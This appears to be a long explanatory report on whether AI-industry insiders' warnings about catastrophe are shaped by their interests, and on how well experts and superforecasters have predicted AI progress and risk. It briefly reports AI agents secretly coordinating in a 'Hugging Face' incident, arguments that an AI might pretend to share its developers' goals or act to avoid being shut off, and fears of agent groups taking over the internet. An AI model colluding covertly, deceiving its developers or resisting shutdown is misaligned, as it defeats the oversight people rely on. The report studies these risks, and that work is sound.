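Declaring an interest can make advice worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005), participants looked briefly at a jar of coins from a distance and guessed how much money it held. Advisers who had seen the jar up close suggested a figure. When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, their suggestions averaged about $16. When they earned more for high guesses, the average was about $20 if the guessers did not know this and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who had not been told. Advisers apparently felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. An AI executive who admits to a commercial interest is therefore not necessarily giving a more balanced account of the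 danger.

These studies show that ordinary, honest people are biased towards their own side. They cannot show how biased AI researchers are, because none of them concerned a catastrophe that nobody has seen, and participants held their roles for about an hour rather than for a career of decades.

### The space shuttle Challenger

People inside one organisation can also disagree widely about a risk. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to about 1 in 100,000 among NASA's managers. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only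 one.

Feynman recounts in his memoirs that he asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a space shuttle main engine would fail. The engineers wrote figures between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager at first avoided giving a number, but said 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' figures than to the manager's.

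Everyone at that table worked for NASA, so their employer cannot explain the difference. The managers were responsible for a launch schedule that NASA had promised to Congress. Contractors felt the pressure too. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued that the weather was too cold for the rubber seals. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company approved the launch.

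The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers and engineers had come, over several years, to accept damage to the seals as normal because every shuttle with damaged seals had returned safely. In her account, the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Even with thousands of pages of testimony, it is hard to separate the effect of pressure from that of honest habit.

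Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If so, AI companies differ from NASA, where leaders were calmer than the staff below them. Nolan, who quotes Marks, gives no figures to support the claim, and Marks was speaking for himself, not the company. Senior staff could be more concerned because they know more, because they own more stock and so have more reason to promote it, or because the most worried people founded the companies and hired everyone else.

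### Who joins AI companies and who leaves

Some people who worry about AI risk leave AI companies. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* lists several safety researchers who resigned, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards until February 2026. In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

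Some people leave AI companies for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. Alex Turner, whom NDTV interviewed, left Google DeepMind in July because Google had signed a Pentagon deal that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu, some feared losing control of AI, others objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment better from outside the companies.

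These people had known about the risks before they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they lost trust in the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise writes that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices, and he wants them to say so to the rivals they turned down (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). So at Anthropic, concern about AI attracts people and later drives some of them away. Concern also persists among those who stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he personally believed there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

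People who fear AI but keep working at an AI company need a reason to stay. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that its staff expect no rival to act as responsibly as they would, so they feel they must build advanced AI first. They may be right, but this belief also allows a worried person to keep a very well-paid job. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. In a company full of people who already fear AI, motivated reasoning may distort their view of competitors more than their view of the technology.

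### What insiders are free to say

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing stock they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Kokotajlo refused, putting about $1.7 million of stock at risk. After the article appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back stock. OpenAI promised not to take anyone's vested stock and released most former staff from the agreement.

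Geoffrey Hinton's case shows that researchers can keep quiet about risks even when no contract requires it. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Loyalty to a company he respected had been enough to restrain him, though he was one of the most famous scientists in the field and, at 75, had little to fear for his career.

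Similar contract terms became public at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over the company's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Current staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. International Business Times' *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive promised on 30 October not to enforce it against people who leave. The company has since dropped lifetime restrictions for new hires but has not changed existing contracts.

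British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, for example about a danger to health and safety. A prediction that AI will escape control in five years may not qualify, since the law protects information that tends to show certain specific failures. One employee thought the clause existed to intimidate people even if no court would uphold it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that the two employees who described the clause to the Washington Post would not give their names.

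Other employees have become much more outspoken. Thirteen people signed the open letter of June 2024, six of them anonymously. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of the leading AI companies, had 1,171 signatories soon after it appeared and later more than 1,300. Its signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of progress.

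The number of signatures is impressive, but signing did not take much courage. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and an employee who signs a letter that her chief executive has signed is not testing how much dissent the company will tolerate. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment.

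The signatories also agreed on less than the headlines implied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the organisers for wording the letter so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned response to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter therefore shows that many insiders fear AI development could move too fast, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

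### Who pays for AI research

Industry has come to dominate the most advanced AI research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, measured this in several ways:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | About 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
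| Largest AI models built by industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024. Many academics also depend on company money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that just over half of the computer-science professors at four leading universities whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies.

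Industry funding on this scale does not necessarily lead researchers to play down the danger. Companies employ many of the world's safety researchers, and academics without access to large models could not run some of the experiments. But the funding does influence which dangers they study. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published since 2022. They found few or none on the safety of many AI systems acting together, and thought companies had little incentive to fill that gap. Two years later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated with each other in the Hugging Face incident. More research might not have prevented it, and companies may do safety work that they never publish. Still, the gap is consistent with what happens in medicine, where sponsors influence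 the evidence by choosing which questions to study.

Companies can also influence safety work by changing who supervises it. In 2026 Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, reports fears that the team will lose some of its independence and its ability to spot threats.

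### Does the industry play the danger down or talk it up?

The usual suspicion is that companies play the danger down to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did. Others think they talk it up. Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Strict licensing would suit them, since a small rival could not afford to comply. (Ng has his own interest here, because he runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups.)

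Warnings about AI may also work as advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because of worries about misuse. The decision made the model famous, and critics called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When Amodei published a long warning about AI in January 2026, Quartz said it also read as a "positioning statement". Other readers thought him sincere. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, for example, Ojha saw him as someone close to the technology trying to describe what is coming.

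Guessing at an executive's sincerity won't get anyone far, and the two theories make different predictions that people can check.

| | If companies play the danger down | If companies talk it up |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | More alarmed than public statements | Calmer than public statements |
| People who give up their stake | Become more alarmed in public | Become calmer |
| Contracts | Discourage criticism | Leave staff free to warn |
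| Rules that would bind the company itself | The company resists them | The company accepts them if they hurt rivals more |

Reports of private conversations suggest that the alarm is sincere. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. New York Times reporters saw messages from an internal Anthropic chat after he resigned, including one in which an employee wrote, "It’s what we’ve all been saying," according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. This evidence is limited because Coxon is one witness, the messages came from staff and not from executives, and the New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. But employees would have no reason to express fear to each other if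 it were only a sales pitch.

People who leave AI companies do not become calmer either. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and he was more alarmed in public than the company had been. He later pledged to donate his equity, according to the contents list of Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. But the leavers who get attention may be unrepresentative, because someone who quits after deciding that the danger is exaggerated is unlikely to attract 115 million views. The contracts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also suggest that the companies wanted less criticism. But the contracts covered every kind of criticism, and many companies outside AI use similar terms.

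The companies' attitude to regulation is more mixed. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI systems. A month later Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of very large models. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared small rivals and burdened the largest companies. OpenAI objected that the bill went too far, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted a law to shut out start-ups.

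Amodei made the most prominent call for restraint in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and a limit on the pace of development, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to write the rules for its own benefit.

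Someone who suspects him of self-interest can find support in the essay. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would suit a company near the front. He also thinks that calls to pause AI made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was still well behind OpenAI. His stated reason is that models were then too weak for extra time to help much in studying their dangers. That is plausible, but so is the suspicion that a slowdown appeals more to someone whose company is ahead.

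In his follow-up essay in November, Amodei called for a law with risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic, as a voluntary experiment, would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90. The waiting periods would total 84 days if six more generations of models followed once AI began improving itself in earnest, an assumption Häggström considered optimistic.

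A draft federal law that Anthropic reportedly circulated is also disputed. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says it would let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only by proving to one particular court in Washington that the risk was imminent. He adds that each order would lapse after 45 days, and that states would lose the power to require safety plans or to stop a model themselves. Wiblin is a critic of the company, and Anthropic could argue that a regulator should need strong evidence before stopping a business. But if he describes the draft correctly, the company's public warnings were much stronger than the controls it proposed.

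Two other facts are only weak evidence for the marketing theory. NDTV reported that Anthropic devoted 94 of the 335 pages in its stock-market prospectus to warnings, including one about a threat to human existence, but US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and lawyers prefer to list too many. The warnings of September 2026 came shortly before a share sale but also shortly after the Hugging Face attack, so either event could explain their timing.

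The fear also predates the companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. They may benefit from the fear now, but they did not invent it to sell their current products.

A company's interest probably differs from one question to another, whereas both theories treat AI risk as a single quantity that the company wants to look large or small. It gains if people think its systems will soon be extremely capable, because customers and investors pay for capability. It also gains if people think its competitors are reckless, because that justifies racing them. It loses if people conclude that it cannot control its own systems, or that the government should be able to stop it at short notice.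 This account fits most of the evidence, including Altman's support for licensing in general and OpenAI's opposition to particular laws. It does not fit Hubinger's statement that Anthropic, his employer, has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A researcher is more believable when he says this about his own employer, against its interest, than when he says how powerful its models will become.

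### Safety researchers and their donors

Many safety researchers outside the AI companies live on grants from funders who fear AI, chiefly Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A researcher who decided that the danger was negligible might lose friends as well as income. Self-selection probably has an even stronger effect than these pressures, because hardly anyone chooses a career in preventing a catastrophe they consider impossible. We would therefore expect the safety researchers in Field's survey to be very concerned whether or not the danger is real.

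A better test is to ask people whose income does not depend on people fearing AI. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Most respondents had no grants that depended on sounding worried, and many had reasons to sound calm. They were less worried than the typical safety researcher but far from dismissive. However, only about 17% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts depends on donors who take the risk seriously.

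The donors' interests are mixed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to safety research, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, so he profits if the company succeeds. Some donors have also paid for criticism of their views. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. One of the two first prizes went to Quintin Pope, who attacked a popular argument that AI systems will suddenly slip out of control as they become more capable. Another winner, David Wheaton, argued that a commonly discussed scenario, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, was less than 1% likely by default. The foundation was willing to reward good objections, but the prizes did not offer anyone a career in making them, and researchers who need an income have to think about their next grant.

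Money pushes safety researchers away from alarm as well as towards it, because someone with the skills to study large models can usually earn far more by helping a company build them. Those who work at non-profits have given up income for their beliefs, which is good evidence that they are sincere. But sincere people can still be biased, as the auditors in the experiments were.

### Critics and their audiences

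Independent critics of the industry depend on audiences who mostly want to hear that the companies have done something wrong. Critics can meet that demand whether they think the risk from AI is large or small. Häggström and Wiblin accuse the companies of recklessness, and their audience expects to hear that an AI company's warnings are too weak. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna (2025), in *The AI Con*, accuse the companies of hype and treat predictions of doom as part of it. Their audience expects to hear that such warnings are a trick.

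Neither audience is eager to hear that a company has behaved reasonably. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and has long depended on funding from Open Philanthropy. He argues that more people should make a living by holding AI companies to account. That may be a good idea, but their livelihoods would depend on continuing to find misconduct to report. He also acknowledges that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing.

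Critics can also repeat the industry's advertising. The historian Lee Vinsel (2021) coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product and objects only that the result is frightening. If the public believes that a company's software can replace every office worker, both the company and a critic who warns that it will do so benefit. Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, does not need subscribers, but he has warned about the dangers of AI for years and would find it awkward to say that Amodei had done enough.

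## Who has predicted AI better, insiders or outsiders?

A forecaster's interests matter less when her forecast has a date, because anyone can later compare it with what happened. Since 2022, researchers have been collecting dated forecasts about AI from people inside and outside the field, and some of those dates have passed.

### What experts and the public expect

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Pew found its experts among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Some of these covered business, policy or ethics, so not all the experts build AI.

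Part of this gap is a disagreement about facts. For example, 62% of the experts thought AI would reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and experts should know more than most people about whether software will soon drive trucks. The public was more pessimistic about jobs overall, with 64% of the adults surveyed expecting fewer, compared with 39% of the experts. That question is more for economists than for engineers.

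Another part of the gap comes from who expects to benefit. Three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, while 43% of the public expected it to harm them. Both groups may be right about themselves. An engineer whose salary is rising and a cashier who expects to lose her job could agree on everything AI will do and still disagree about whether the effect is positive.

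The two groups were much closer on what they wanted. More than half of each wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Working for a company may make people trust companies more, but people who distrust companies may also choose to work elsewhere.

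The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters have a record of accurate short-term forecasts but usually no expertise in the subject. The survey is monthly, and its experts include economists as well as computer scientists, according to the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the April–May 2026 round, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years (the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

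Most of the panel's public members had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but the 42% still does not mean that Americans have become more positive about AI since Pew's survey. The superforecasters' answer is more informative because most of them have no career in AI to protect, yet they were more hopeful than the experts. A stake in the industry therefore cannot be the only reason people expect AI to do good.

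Someone can expect AI to do good and still fear a catastrophe. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 68% of them thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

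The researchers' forecasts also depended heavily on how AI Impacts worded the question. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when this would happen. They had only a few minutes to think about each question, whereas participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had months.

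### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risks with the institute, 89 of them were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Rose Hadshar, who did the same for AI, gives these numbers the other way round, but her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk.)

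Neither group was typical. The superforecasters had earned the title in a 2015 study or had come top in later forecasting contests. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of the volunteers who enter such contests, and those volunteers already like forecasting. Their results show what outsiders with an exceptional record can do, but give no reason to trust a physicist or magazine publisher who has never tracked the accuracy of their predictions.

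The experts came from several subjects, and only about thirty of them answered as AI experts. Of the fourteen experts on biological risk, eight were graduate students. The Forecasting Research Institute had recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk. According to the full report, as quoted in a reader's comment under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. Field found that people who know the arguments about AI safety tend to be more worried, so this way of recruiting probably raised the experts' estimates.

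Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the institute merged the groups and let everyone revise their answers. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations. The table shows each group's median forecasts for AI, with half the group giving a higher figure and half a lower one.

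| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts gave extinction caused by AI by 2100 about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did. But experts in general were also more pessimistic about other dangers, and put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. Knowing about neural networks would not make someone more afraid of nuclear war, so part of the gap probably reflects a general difference in how people think about disasters.

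Hadshar summarises the arguments the teams wrote down. Those who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, that it might act first to prevent people from shutting it off, and that it would need to succeed only once. Few of these arguments depend on the details of model training, which may be why superforecasters felt able to disagree with specialists.

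Their disagreement about the size of the risk made little difference to what they wanted to do about it. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such catastrophes, and again when asked what they would have 100 additional researchers work on. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only in a survey after the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on prevention.

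### Why nobody changed their mind

The tournament's organisers hoped that the experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts had the knowledge and the superforecasters had the skill at prediction, so together they should have been able to agree on good forecasts. They did not agree, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

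Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially when nobody could prove them wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Several participants blamed the format. They recalled exchanging written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and one said that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter cited dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Limited discussion may therefore partly explain why participants failed to persuade each other.

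The institute could not reward people for being right about 2100, so for distant dates it rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. Participants who predicted others' answers well gave lower estimates of the risk. The five AI experts who did this best put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. But five is a small sample, and nobody knows whether people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future. Hadshar adds that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

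Very small probabilities are also hard to express. The institute also surveyed the public, whose estimates of extinction risk fell about a million-fold when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the format affected tournament participants less, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute did not test it in the tournament, so the experts' 3% may partly reflect how the institute asked.

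### How the early forecasts turned out

Researchers often measure a forecaster's accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ann gives an event a 25% chance and Bob gives it 10%. If it happens, Ann scores 0.75² = 0.56 and Bob scores 0.9² = 0.81. If it does not, Ann scores 0.06 and Bob scores 0.01.

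One event is weak evidence of which of them is the better forecaster. Suppose Ann gives a 25% chance to each of ten different events, and Bob gives 10%. If only one happens, Bob has the better average score, 0.09 against 0.11. If two happen, Ann's is slightly better, 0.16 against 0.17. Anyone who looked only at the events that happened would always conclude that Ann was better.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is roughly the gap between an average participant and one who is more accurate than 57% of participants. This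 difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of tournament participants. The people in that sample may have put in less effort than those who had signed up for months of forecasting. Still, a good forecasting record seems to make up for a lack of expertise, at least over two or three years, in a way that a good education alone does not.

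Individually, these forecasters did not beat either of two simple computer rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the recent trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, so they rewarded caution, much as "no earlier than" dates did on Brooks's scorecard. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

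AI was one area where cautious forecasts did badly. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table shows the chance each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
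| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters all four times, as one would expect if working on a subject helps people see where it is going. But all four events happened, so the comparison favours whoever expected more to happen. The four are also not really separate tests, because progress in language models was behind all of them.

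The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' error was larger. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts better only for AI. Enthusiasm for one's own subject could produce both results, so the experts' lead on AI may not be entirely due to knowledge.

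### Does the record show whose risk estimate to trust?

Participants who had been more accurate so far did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of risk than the others. The institute divided them into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

A weak link would have been hard to detect, since participants' scores came from only 38 questions, many of them not about AI. But there is no strong reason to expect a link, because someone could be excellent at predicting test scores two years ahead and have no particular insight into whether people could control a far more capable system.

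The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are somewhat relevant to their estimates of risk, because by their own reasoning faster progress should make them more worried. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or would transform the economy just as much. On this assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

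So a superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming by 2070 would still be calmer than an expert who was unsure about it. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before both groups made the assumption and six times afterwards. They disagreed about when AGI would come, but they disagreed much more about what would happen next. (The comparison is rough, because the later question did not say that AI had to be the cause, and only 21 to 23 experts answered.)

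### Forecasts since 2025

Even after these surprises, the expert panel still underestimated AI progress on at least one test. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how well the best AI model would do on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

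The small size of the test exaggerates what looks like five years' progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out that the test had only fifteen problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three. The result was still better than the experts had expected.

In April 2026 the institute asked a similar question about the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecasts for the record at the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

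By then AI had passed the public's forecast for the whole year and had nearly reached those of the superforecasters and experts. The institute had also asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Mythos's result was less than one and a half doublings away from eight hours, and the record had just doubled in a few weeks. Progress could slow, but it would have to slow a great deal for the later dates to be right.

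In the 2022 tournament the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts, but by spring 2026 they expected slightly faster progress on some questions. The institute had twice asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's barely moved. The superforecasters may have responded more readily to the news because they habitually check their forecasts, although they also started lower than the experts.

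Both groups thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century. Assuming it does, the median superforecaster now expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. To count as AGI, a system had to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as they do.

An early question to the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would later choose each as the best description of what had happened. The institute at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. But if every panellist were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the average answer for "rapid" would be 25%, even though nobody gave it any chance of being the majority's verdict. Readers complained about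 this in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and one of them recorded that the institute had revised both the report and the post. The panel's question about AGI also depends on what panellists will say later, but it avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of them will agree.

### What would change their minds?

After the tournament, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagreed about AI risk tried to work out why. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues ran it in 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical, and published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute had chosen people whose views were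 far apart, so these figures do not represent experts or superforecasters in general.

Over about eight weeks the participants discussed each other's arguments, and again neither side moved much. They also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average they expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

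The two groups agreed much more about the very long term. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might come and how complete it would be. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly enough for people to adapt.

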